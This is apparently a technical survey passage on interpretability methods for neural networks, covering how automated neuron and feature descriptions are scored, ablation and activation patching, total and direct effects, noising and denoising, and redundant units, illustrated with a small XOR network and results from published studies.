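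OpenAI's web summary *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that over 1,000 descriptions of neurons scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. It says the descriptions record a correlation without explaining its mechanism, so even a high-scoring one could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. The descriptions also don't cover what the unit does downstream. For example, a unit that activates on full stops might help the model predict a capital letter or count sentences.

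### Testing the best descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested a random sample of 300 from the roughly 1,700 descriptions that scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put each into a sentence. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the unit and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the passages fitted the description. They counted any activation above zero as firing and checked the test sentences by hand.

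Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random units. One unit, described as responding to days of the week, activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. It also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 descriptions, the original score did not predict accuracy. Its correlation with F1 was −0.1.

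A poor description can score well if the test texts rarely include the cases it gets wrong. Huang and colleagues imagine a unit that activates only on "2000" but has the description "years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description predicts is wrong, but the top-activating texts will all contain "2000", so only a random text containing "2001" could reveal the error. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that five random texts include one is about 0.5 per cent.

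Counting every activation above zero is a strict test of recall, because OpenAI claimed only that these descriptions accounted for most of a unit's strongest activations. But this strictness does not explain the low precision, since more than a third of the phrases that fitted a description did not activate the unit at all.

Huang and colleagues also ran interchange interventions on units that supposedly represented concepts such as numbers or places. On most tasks, units chosen using GPT-4's descriptions affected the model's answers about as little as randomly chosen units did. Units chosen because their activations correlated with the concept on the test inputs had much larger effects.

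Oikarinen and colleagues have since tested whether 18 of these measures fall when a correct description becomes too narrow, because labels are deleted at random, or too broad, because labels are added at random. Only five met this minimum requirement: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the overlap measure in the table above, and the area under the precision–recall curve. Correlation failed when they calculated it on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs, the shortcut that Huang and colleagues had criticised.

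### Features from sparse autoencoders

Many units are polysemantic, so Bills and colleagues also searched for weighted combinations of units that were easier to describe. In layer 10, these combinations had an average explanation score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for single units. Sparse autoencoders now find such combinations in large numbers.

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to copy a layer's activations by way of a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. If a is the list of the layer's activations, a simple version computes f = ReLU(Wa + b) and then reconstructs the layer as

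a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c.

Training adjusts W, b, c and the d's to make the copy accurate while keeping few of the f's above zero at once. Each f is a feature's activation, and its d is a pattern across the layer's units. A feature is a node in the auxiliary network, not a neuron in the language model. To raise or lower a feature, an experimenter adds or subtracts its pattern, which usually changes many units together.

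Researchers describe features the same way they describe units, and have added tests that take less compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that a feature is active in less than 0.01 per cent of the relevant contexts, so a description should above all distinguish active contexts from inactive ones. In one test, detection, a language model uses the description to judge whether each text activates the feature. In another, fuzzing, it judges whether the marked words within a text fit the description.

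van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found that the scores depend heavily on incidental choices. They varied the source of the texts, the random sample of examples, the model that wrote the description, and the wording. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the sample alone accounted for 59 per cent of the variance, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7 per cent. Average scores looked stable, but the ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict under every measure except fuzzing. Anyone who picks out a few features to study because they scored well is relying partly on luck.

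A scorer can do well without reading the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) analysed stored fuzzing results for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The pipeline had cropped each active text around its strongest activation, so the middle token was almost always marked when the right answer was "yes". A rule that checked only whether this token was marked had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on "yes" and "no" cases) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions. However, Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code. If the pipeline instead placed the marks on inactive texts at random, the rule would score 0.880 and would no longer be clearly better than the language models on most runs.

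When Chen cut the texts at random points to remove this cue, one commercial scorer averaged a correlation of 0.331 using the real descriptions and 0.013 using shuffled ones, so the descriptions do contain information about when a feature is active. But Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that features from language models with random weights often had scores similar to those from trained models. A feature can be easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing, so a good score does not show that the feature contributes to anything the network learned to do.

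### Missing suppressors and mere correlations

Top-activating examples also hide inhibition. They rarely contain anything that suppresses the unit, so an observer doesn't see what had to be absent for it to fire. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) propose looking at the inputs that activate a unit least, with activation measured before a ReLU sets negative values to zero.

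They tested this on image classifiers. For each channel (a set of units that apply the same weights at different places in the image), they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. In the network VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with a patch from the images that activated the channel least. In ResNet-50, the corresponding averages were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. Patches showing Leonbergers, a dog breed, suppressed one channel that helped the network recognise border collies.

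Hesse and colleagues also tried patches showing concepts that Mu and Andreas's method had marked with NOT. In VGG19, these patches lowered the activation to 2.51, while random patches lowered it to 2.53 in the same channels. A NOT in those descriptions means that the concept and the activation seldom occur in the same place, which can be true even if the concept has no effect on the unit.

A pattern of firing between two units also doesn't establish that one drives the other. Hu and Tian (2022), in *Neuron Dependency Graphs*, extracted approximate rules such as "when unit 28 activates, unit 31 activates" from a classifier of handwritten digits. The rules held on new images, but similar rules also held between units in two separately trained networks, where neither unit could influence the other. To establish causes within a single network, Hu and Tian then changed its activations and made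 it predict a digit of their choice.

### Making the unit's activation the target

Pasting a patch into an image shows that something in it affects a unit, but not which earlier units carry the effect. Upstream tracing looks for these by treating the unit's activation as the quantity to explain:

1. Choose an input on which the target unit is active, and record its activation.
2. Replace the activation of one earlier unit, let everything downstream recompute, and record the target's new activation.
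3. Restore the earlier unit and repeat with the others. Keep those that change the target by more than a chosen amount.

For a given input, the effect of an earlier unit U on the target unit T is T's original activation minus its activation after the intervention do(U = u′). A positive effect means U's actual value made T's activation higher than u′ would have, and a negative effect means it made T's activation lower. The effect depends on the choice of u′. Zero is a natural choice for a feature from a sparse autoencoder because most features are at zero most of the time, but Mueller notes that zero is harder to justify for an ordinary unit.

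This test differs from an ordinary circuit search only in what the experimenter measures, but that choice can determine which causes it reveals. In the small network that computes the larger of two numbers, lowering the second input from 3 to 2 changed Y₁ but not the output, so the test would reveal the second input as a cause only if the experimenter measured Y₁. Like the but-for test, changing one unit at a time can miss redundant causes.

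### How Pythia continues a list

Mueller's study of Pythia 70M applied this idea to the sparse autoencoder feature that had seemed to have no causes when the logits were the target. The feature belonged to a circuit, published by Samuel Marks and colleagues in 2024, that continues numbered lists. This seemingly single behaviour combined two mechanisms. One promotes the next item in an ordered list, and the other, induction, copies items from earlier in the text.

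The feature, in layer 3, belongs to the first mechanism. With its activation as the target, Mueller found two routes leading to it:

| Layer | Number route | Comma route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Particular numbers | Any comma |
| 1 | Lists of numbers in any order | Commas in lists of numbers |
| 2 | Increasing sequences of numbers | Commas and items in comma-separated lists of numbers |

These detectors fed into induction features that were active only in certain contexts, such as number sequences, and those features supported the succession feature. Tracing its causes showed that the succession feature mainly responds to numbers, although it had seemed to promote the next item in any ordered list.

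The links in this graph are based on interventions, but Mueller assigned the labels by hand after inspecting when each feature was active and which logits changed most when it was ablated. The label "increasing sequences of numbers" could therefore be wrong, like other descriptions, even if the link from that feature is real. The study covers one feature in a small model, on one group of similar texts. It also doesn't show that any raw neuron in Pythia detects increasing sequences.

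### Which causes to keep

Mueller's result means researchers must choose which causes to keep in the graph. They can require every cause to affect the output, but this drops features that explain the intermediate steps, because one feature can affect a second, and the second can affect the output, without the first affecting the output. Or they can keep every feature that affects some later feature in the graph, but the graph soon becomes unreadable. If each feature has ten causes in the layer before, a trace back through four layers could reach 10,000 features in the earliest layer alone.

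Some of these causes will be of little interest. Mueller's graph included features active inside citations that contain a number in square brackets. These features affected the succession feature, but perhaps only because the texts happened to contain many citations. Mueller would prioritise features that do more to shorten the explanation, which favours detectors for lists of numbers over detectors for citations. More varied texts should also help, since a cause that matters in only one kind of text is less likely to pass the threshold.

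Which causes to include depends on what the graph is for. The features that affect the output may be enough for editing or pruning a model. Predicting how the model will behave on unfamiliar lists also requires knowing what the succession feature responds to, which means including some of the local causes. The Pythia study suggests a workable compromise, which is to trace back from the output first and then from any important feature that seems to have no causes. This adds detail where the first graph has a gap without expanding every branch.

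Another response is to leave the graph large and automate reading it. *ADAG* (2026) uses language models to describe groups of nodes, separately by the text that activates them and by the continuations they promote. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tests descriptions by asking a language model to pick the right one from a list of ten, or to use a description to pick the five texts out of ten that activated the feature. All ten texts strongly activated some unit or feature, so the model can't succeed just by telling active texts from inactive ones. But a description that fits only a feature's strongest activations could still pass.

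## Removing or replacing the activation of one unit

To find out what a unit's activation does to the output, researchers change the activation, let the rest of the network recompute, and measure the output. Tracing what drives a unit uses the same intervention, but researchers measure another unit instead of the output.

### The procedure

The experimenter chooses an input, a unit, a replacement value and an output measure. They run the network on the input and record the measure, then run it again with the unit held at the replacement value. The difference between the two measurements is the effect of the unit's actual activation compared with the replacement. Activation patching takes the replacement value from an extra run on another input.

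*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, gives an example with three runs of a language model. In the first two, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run uses the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the change in this context. The example patches a whole layer at one position in the text, but the steps are the same for a single unit.

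The choice of the other prompt determines what a patching experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the activations on "The Colosseum is in" carry several pieces of information, including the language, the landmark and the fact that the sentence is about a location. Zeroing a unit removes whatever it contributes to any of these. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes only the language, so a unit can affect the output in one comparison but not the other. Patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden finds components that treat the two leaders differently, but misses components that respond to both in the same way, such as one that establishes that the answer is a country.

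### One network with several replacement values

The earlier XOR network with two ReLU units, here called h₁ and h₂, is small enough to show every result:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- y = h₁ − 2h₂

For the input (0, 0), both units and the output are 0. For (1, 0) and (0, 1), h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and y is 1. For (1, 1), h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1 and y is 0. Averaged over the four inputs, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0.25. The table shows what happens on the input (1, 0) when an experimenter replaces one or both activations.

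| Replacement | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h₁ set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h₂ set to zero | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h₁ set to its average | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h₂ set to its average | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| h₁ patched from (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| h₂ patched from (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Both patched from (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who used only zeros as replacements would conclude that h₁ caused the output and h₂ did nothing, while someone who used only averages would conclude the opposite. Both results are correct because an effect is always relative to the replacement value. Setting h₂ to zero changed nothing because it was already zero, and setting h₁ to its average changed nothing because it was already at its average, so neither result shows that the unit is irrelevant.

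Even the direction of the effect depends on the replacement value. With h₁ at 1, the output was higher than it would have been with h₁ at 0, but lower than it would have been with h₁ at 2 and h₂ unchanged. A claim about the effect of h₁ on the output is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the replacement value.

Heimersheim and Nanda consider averages slightly more principled than zeros. But Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that in networks trained on small photographs, setting units to their averages did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. A possible reason is that some units are usually at zero and rarely near their average. The unit h₂, for example, is zero for three of the four inputs and never takes its average value of 0.25. ReLU units that are mostly off would behave in the same way.

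### Total and direct effects

A change to one unit can reach the output by several routes. Let U be the unit, u′ the replacement value, M all the later units between U and the output, and m the values those units had in the original run. For a given input:

- Total effect = y − y under do(U = u′)
- Direct effect = y − y under do(U = u′, M = m)

The total effect of changing a unit's activation includes the effects of any resulting changes in later units, while the direct effect is measured with those units held at their original activations. In the XOR network the two effects are equal because neither hidden unit feeds the other. They can differ if h₂ takes its input from h₁, so that h₂ = max(0, h₁ − 1). This rewired network has the same activations and outputs as the original on all four inputs.

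Patching h₁ from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (1, 0) raises it from 1 to 2. If h₂ can respond, it rises to 1 and the output falls to 0, so the total effect is 1 − 0 = 1. If h₂ is held at 0, the output rises to 2, so the direct effect is 1 − 2 = −1. The actual activation of h₁ therefore raised the output as measured by the total effect and lowered it as measured by the direct effect. The total effect is the one to use for finding what the output would have been, while the direct effect describes the connection from h₁ to the output. If h₁ is replaced with zero instead, both effects are 1, because h₂ stays at 0 either way.

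Holding everything else fixed is an extreme case of path patching, which lets a change reach only one chosen later component. Heimersheim and Nanda use path patching to distinguish two arrangements that look identical under ordinary patching. In the first, A affects C only through B. In the second, A affects C directly, and B takes A as input and strengthens or weakens the result. The rewired XOR network has the second arrangement, since h₂ takes h₁ as input and lowers the output.

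In a language model, an experimenter can estimate a neuron's direct effect without running the model again. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes how each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to a running total that passes from layer to layer. Its direct contribution to a token's logit, before a final rescaling, is therefore its activation times a number computed from the weights. This estimate is less reliable for neurons further from the output. It also leaves out the responses of later units, which sometimes partly compensate for an ablated neuron and so reduce its total effect.

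Mueller follows a common but potentially confusing usage in which the change in output after patching a unit is called its "indirect effect". The effect is indirect relative to the input. Changing "manager" to "managers" affects the output along many routes, and patching one unit isolates the part that runs through that unit. Relative to the unit, the same quantity is a total effect, because all the later units can respond to the patch.

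### Choosing an output measure

The choice of output measure can hide or exaggerate an effect. Suppose the XOR network answers "yes" when y is at least 0.5. Setting h₂ to its average halves the output on (1, 0), but the answer stays "yes", so a measure based on accuracy would show no effect for this input.

Heimersheim and Nanda compare the measures that researchers use for language models. They advise against using accuracy to search for relevant components, because many components usually contribute a little and accuracy reflects only the one that happens to make the answer right. Probability is flawed because a component that adds 2 to an answer's logit can raise that answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They most trust the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, which changes by the same amount in both cases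 and is unaffected by anything that raises both logits equally.

The logit difference can also mislead, because it grows whether the right answer becomes more likely or the wrong one becomes less likely. If the unpatched run favours the wrong answer, a patch that only damages the model may lower that answer's logit and so look like a repair. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several measures and checking the individual logits, which takes little computation compared with running the model.

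### Ablating units in image classifiers

The table for the XOR network covers a single input, but most studies of image classifiers average over thousands of images. The effect on one input can differ from the average effect. For example, zeroing h₂ changes nothing on (1, 0), but on (1, 1) it changes the output from the correct value of 0 to 2.

Morcos and colleagues used ablation to test whether a unit that responds mainly to one class matters more than other units. They studied a network with two hidden layers trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer network trained on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, and a 50-layer network trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. In the last two networks, each "unit" was a whole channel, which is larger than a single node. The other studies of image networks described here also ablated whole channels.

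They measured each unit's selectivity as (μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest), where μ_max is its average activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5, and one that responds only to dogs has a selectivity of 1. They then zeroed the units one at a time and recorded how much worse the network did on test images.

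A unit's selectivity hardly predicted how much damage removing it did. The rank correlation was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks, where removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that explaining networks through their most selective units may be misleading. They noted that they had measured selectivity for whole classes, not for features such as shapes or textures.

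Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but measured the change in accuracy for each class separately. One unit in AlexNet, an image classifier they had trained to recognise 365 types of place, responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Such losses barely change overall accuracy because a 23-point fall in one class out of 365 lowers it by about 0.06 points.

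More than half the units in the bed unit's layer each lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points when removed. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Removing more selective units lowered overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but lowered accuracy more on the class most affected. The two studies can both be right because they measured different effects of removing a unit.

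Reporting the worst-hit of 365 classes favours large drops in accuracy, because with 200 test images per class, some classes will lose a few points by chance. But chance would not explain why removing the waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs, while the classes that improved slightly had no evident connection with the unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful*, however, that the class a unit was selective for was not always the one that lost the most accuracy. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that some units were important for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

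In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) guarded against this kind of selection by ranking units on one set of images and testing the ranking on another. They zeroed each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another place classifier, without retraining the network. The four units whose removal hurt classification of ski resorts the most detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. They then removed sets of units and tested how well the network could tell ski resorts from all other places, a test on which guessing would be right half the time.

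| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% |

Removing the top 20 units reduced accuracy across all places only slightly, from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent. These are the study's best-known figures, but they measure the effect of removing sets of units together. The study used the single-unit experiments only to rank the units, and no single unit accounts for the network's ability to recognise ski resorts.

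Bau and colleagues also intervened on a network that generates pictures of buildings. Removing 20 units associated with trees erased more than half the tree pixels, and the network filled in parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Turning on 20 units associated with doors added a door where one was plausible, such as in place of a window, but not in the sky or on a tree. The same change can thus have a large effect in one context and none in another, so an average effect may describe few individual cases well.

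### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos object that ablation cannot show whether a network needs selective units. It removes a unit from a network whose other weights developed on the assumption that the unit would be there. The effect may also be small only because other units carry the same information. They therefore intervened on training instead, adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

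loss = classification error − α × average selectivity.

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. The researchers trained 20 networks from different starting points for each value of α. In ResNet18, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering selectivity raised test accuracy by over 2 per cent. In ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, they could cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 while changing accuracy by only 2 per cent. Rewarding selectivity made every type of network they tested perform significantly worse. They also checked whether the penalty had merely moved selectivity from single units to weighted mixtures of units, and found that it seemed to suppress selectivity in both.

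*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports a follow-up in which less selective networks were more robust to natural corruptions of their images. It suggests that examining the class selectivity of single neurons may mislead researchers trying to understand networks. This goes further than the experiments warrant. They show that a network can learn to classify images with hardly any class-selective units, but not that a network with such units makes no use of them. The bed unit still matters for recognising bedrooms in its own network, even if another network could recognise them without one.

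### A single neuron in a language model

Replacing the activation of one neuron in Llama-3-8B-Instruct roughly halved the model's preference for the right verdict on whether a statement was true or false. Ahmad and colleagues gave the model pairs of short statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted. For each statement, they measured the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus that of the words for the wrong one. They then replaced the activation of one neuron in layer 18 with its activation on the other statement of the pair. Across 532 pairs, the margin, summed over the two statements in a pair, fell from 7.78 to 3.67, a drop of 52.7 per cent.

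This is a large effect for one neuron out of hundreds of thousands, but the rest of the model outweighed the neuron's opposite signal, so the average margin still favoured the right answer. The weights are consistent with this result, because the neuron's output directly raises the logits of "true" and "yes" and lowers those of "false". In the three other models that Ahmad and colleagues tested, two neurons were needed to account for a similar share.

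The researchers noticed the neuron because its activation separated true from false statements especially sharply, but only the intervention could show that later layers used the difference. The experiment covers one question format and one position in the text, and includes only pairs that the model had answered correctly, so it doesn't show that the neuron represents truth in general, or that it would affect the output if the model were writing an essay instead of giving a one-word verdict.

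Ahmad and colleagues also propose a scale for comparing replacement values. If m is the midpoint between a unit's activations on two paired inputs, and Δ is its activation on the second minus its activation on the first, then a replacement value v has the dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the unit at its original value, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the value from the other input. In the XOR network, let the original input be (1, 0) and the other input be (1, 1). For h₁, m is 1.5 and Δ is 1. Setting h₁ to its average of 1 is a dose of 1, which leaves it unchanged, while setting it to zero is a dose of 3, which moves it away from its value on (1, 1). For h₂, m is 0.5 and Δ is 1, so setting it to zero is a dose of 1 and setting it to its average is a dose of 0.5.

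Zero and average ablation can be hard to compare across prompts because the data determine their dose on this scale, and the dose differs for every pair of inputs. When a unit's activations on the two inputs are nearly the same, Δ is small, so a replacement value that looks ordinary can be a very large dose. An average over many prompts may therefore combine slight changes with extreme ones. The scale doesn't determine which dose is right, and it requires a natural pair of inputs.

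### Corrupting one component or restoring one

Patching can run in two directions between a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which is an altered version of it. Noising puts an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to find what breaks the behaviour. Denoising puts an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to find what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric.

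Take a gate whose inputs, A and B, are both on in the clean run and both off in the corrupted run.

| Gate | Corrupt A in the clean run | Restore A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Output goes off | Output stays off |
| A or B | Output stays on | Output comes on |

Corrupting one component at a time (noising) finds components joined by AND, where the output needs all of them, and restoring one at a time (denoising) finds components joined by OR, where any one is enough. Noising is the but-for test applied inside a network, so it misses overdetermined causes. Denoising resembles a test of whether a component belongs to a sufficient set, but is weaker because it shows only that the component's clean value is enough when everything else has its corrupted value.

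A null result in either direction is easy to misread. In the AND gate, restoring A alone does not change the output because the information in B is also missing, even though the gate needs the information in A. *PatchLens* states that an unchanged output means the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, which is not true in this case.

If restoring a unit's clean activation recovers the behaviour, that doesn't show that the unit did most of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". When the corrupted prompts are random words, noising shows that the head, the neuron and both input words are necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean activation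 already reflects what the head and both words contributed. The later a unit is, the more of the earlier computation its activation reflects.

In the XOR network, with (1, 0) as the clean input and (1, 1) as the corrupted one, corrupting h₁ raises the output by 1 and corrupting h₂ lowers it by 2. In the corrupted run, restoring h₁ lowers the output by 1 and restoring h₂ raises it by 2. The output is a weighted sum of h₁ and h₂, with weights of 1 and −2. Each unit's effect therefore has the same size in both directions, and neither gate describes the network.

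Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add this additive case to AND and OR gates and call it an ADDER gate. Noising recovers all the parts of AND and ADDER gates, and denoising recovers all the parts of OR and ADDER gates, so they run both searches. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate.

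To check this sorting, they removed one or two connections into the same component of GPT-2 small as it completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The effects were as expected for each type of gate. For AND gates, removing two connections changed the output about as much as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two changed the output much more than removing one.

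Most methods of finding circuits use noising, so they tend to keep one branch of an OR gate and drop the rest. Which branch they keep can depend on the search order or random starting values. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, combining noising with denoising gave circuits that varied less between random starts. Removing these circuits from the model also did more damage, which suggests that the circuits had left less out. But when run by themselves, they matched the full model's output about as well as circuits found by noising alone.

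The method depends on the two searches being equally strict. If the noising search keeps many more connections, some ADDER connections will look like parts of AND gates. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by keeping equal numbers of connections from both searches, a workable convention that doesn't measure how many there should be. Their gates also join attention heads and whole blocks of units instead of single neurons. The definitions leave out inhibition, so a unit like h₂, whose activation lowers the output, is not part of an AND, OR or ADDER gate. Heimersheim and Nanda call such negative components an unsolved problem for judging circuits, because a search that finds half the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can seem to recover the behaviour completely.

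### Unnatural activations and dormant pathways

When only h₁ was replaced with its value from (1, 1), the output was 2, which the XOR network never produces on its four inputs. Each activation occurs on at least one of those inputs, but h₁ is 2 only when h₂ is 1, so the combination created by the replacement never occurs.

Heimersheim and Nanda favour patching partly because it tends to keep activations closer to normal than ablation does. An older form of corruption, adding random noise to the representation of the input words, is less dependable because with slightly too little noise, the model can still give the right answer, which leaves nothing to restore. But the XOR network shows that even patching from a well-chosen input can't guarantee a natural state.

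A related problem arises when researchers patch a weighted mixture of units instead of a single one. Ahmad and colleagues note that such a patch may act through dormant parallel pathways, and that others contest this claim. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, who raised the problem in 2023, called it an interpretability illusion. A small network illustrates the worry. It has one input, x, and three hidden units:

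- A = x, but nothing reads A.
- B = 0 on every input, although it connects to the output with a weight of 2.
- C = x, and it connects to the output with a weight of 1.

The output is 2B + C, which equals x because B is 0 and C equals x. We can run the network on x = 0 and patch in the sum A + B from the run on x = 1, leaving the difference A − B unchanged. The sum becomes 1 and the difference stays at 0, so A and B both become 0.5. The output is then 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1, the same as for x = 1. The patch appears to have found where the network stores x, although it never changed C. It worked by using the information in A to turn on B, whose connection to the output is never active in ordinary operation.

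Patching single units avoids the mistake in this network. Patching A does nothing because nothing later in the network depends on it, and patching B does nothing because B is 0 in both runs. Only patching C changes the output to 1. A single-unit patch gives each unit a value it actually takes, whereas patching a mixture can give a unit such as B a value it never takes. Mixtures are still useful when no single unit carries the information, but this example is a reason to check them.

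Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued in reply that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers explanations most people would accept. The dispute matters less to someone who only wants to control the output, since the patch in the example does change it. It matters a great deal if the claim is that the network ordinarily computes its output from A + B, because that requires the route to be active on ordinary inputs, and in the example it is inactive on them.

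### What a successful patch establishes

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that, in general, controlling a behaviour is not the same as explaining it. If patching a set of components changes the output on average over some prompts, then intervening on those components is enough to control the behaviour. Researchers often then call the components "the mechanism", which implies that the behaviour needs them and that no others would do, but the patch shows neither.

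Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's division of causal questions into three levels: association, intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case. They place patching results on the second level, because these describe average effects over a set of prompts, and claims of necessity on the third. They checked 186 claims from 50 papers against these limits and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. This count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and they attribute the problem more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

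An average can hide effects on individual inputs. Replacing h₁ in the XOR network with its average over all four inputs leaves the average output at 0.5, so the average effect is zero. But the output changes from 0 to 1 on (0, 0) and from 0 to −1 on (1, 1).

The argument is less persuasive where it treats necessity in a particular case as impossible to establish. Joshi and colleagues say that such a claim needs a structural model that specifies what to hold fixed. For the units of a trained network, the weights already provide that model, so researchers can test a claim of necessity once they specify the replacement value. Testing is harder for variables such as "refusal" or "honesty", because researchers must first decide which activations correspond to the variable.

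Joshi and colleagues, like Heimersheim and Nanda, recommend testing in both directions. If corrupting a unit breaks the behaviour and restoring it brings the behaviour back, the unit is both necessary and sufficient for the difference between those two runs. Every bottleneck along the route would pass both tests, so the unit may not be the only one that does, as the neuron in the Nobel example shows. Showing that an explanation is unique requires ruling out the alternatives. Méloux and colleagues tried to do this by exhaustive search in networks with six hidden units, but nobody can do it for the true-or-false neuron in Llama.

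## Experiments on redundant and backup units

Ablating a single unit can fail to reveal its contribution to an output, because other units produce the output once it is gone. Mueller argues that this happens systematically in neural networks. Everyday events seldom have two simultaneous causes with the same effect, such as two rocks hitting a bottle at the same instant. But a layer of 1,000 units has 1,000 simultaneous causes, and some of them are likely to affect a later unit in much the same way. Engineers can also prune a trained network, or train a smaller one to imitate it, without losing much performance, which suggests a good deal of redundancy.

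### Causes that a one-at-a-time search misses

In Mueller's example, two units, A₁ and A₂, feed a third, B, whose response levels off, so either one alone raises B almost as much as both together. As an illustration with invented numbers, let A₁ and A₂ each be 0 or 1, and let B = 1/(1 + e^(4 − 8(A₁ + A₂))). B is 0.018 when both are off, 0.982 when one is on, and almost exactly 1 when both are on. When both are on, switching off either one lowers B by 0.018, while switching off both lowers it by 0.982. A search that tests units one at a time and keeps those with an effect of at least 0.05 would therefore miss both.

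The two units can have different functions. In Mueller's hypothetical example, A₁ detects geographical terms, A₂ detects political terms and B predicts the names of countries. If every test question contained both kinds of term, A₁ and A₂ would look interchangeable. Questions containing only one kind would reveal the difference, so the choice of test inputs partly determines which causes a search can find.

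Mueller objects to accepting a few missed causes in exchange for a quick search, because the missed causes may not be a random sample. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the search will miss the same kinds of information every time. He doesn't show which kinds these are, so the size of the bias is unknown.

Another reply is that effects in neural networks are graded, so even a redundant unit usually has some measurable effect, like the 0.018 above. Mueller accepts that graded measures make partial causes easier to handle, but says units with overlapping effects are still hard to find by changing one at a time. Researchers also turn graded effects into yes-or-no answers when they set a threshold for including a component in a circuit. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 would include A₁ and A₂, but also any irrelevant unit with an effect above 0.01.

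Mueller concedes that in 2024 nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. In these models the effects of separate causes usually add together, so an experimenter can detect the difference each one makes. The OR gates that Chen, Yang and colleagues later reported in GPT-2 small are closer to an example, but they join attention heads and whole blocks of units rather than single units.

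### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Language models provide better evidence of preemption, in which a backup acts only when the main cause is missing. The best-known case involves attention heads, several of which work in parallel within an attention layer. Each head outputs a long list of numbers, so it is larger than a unit.

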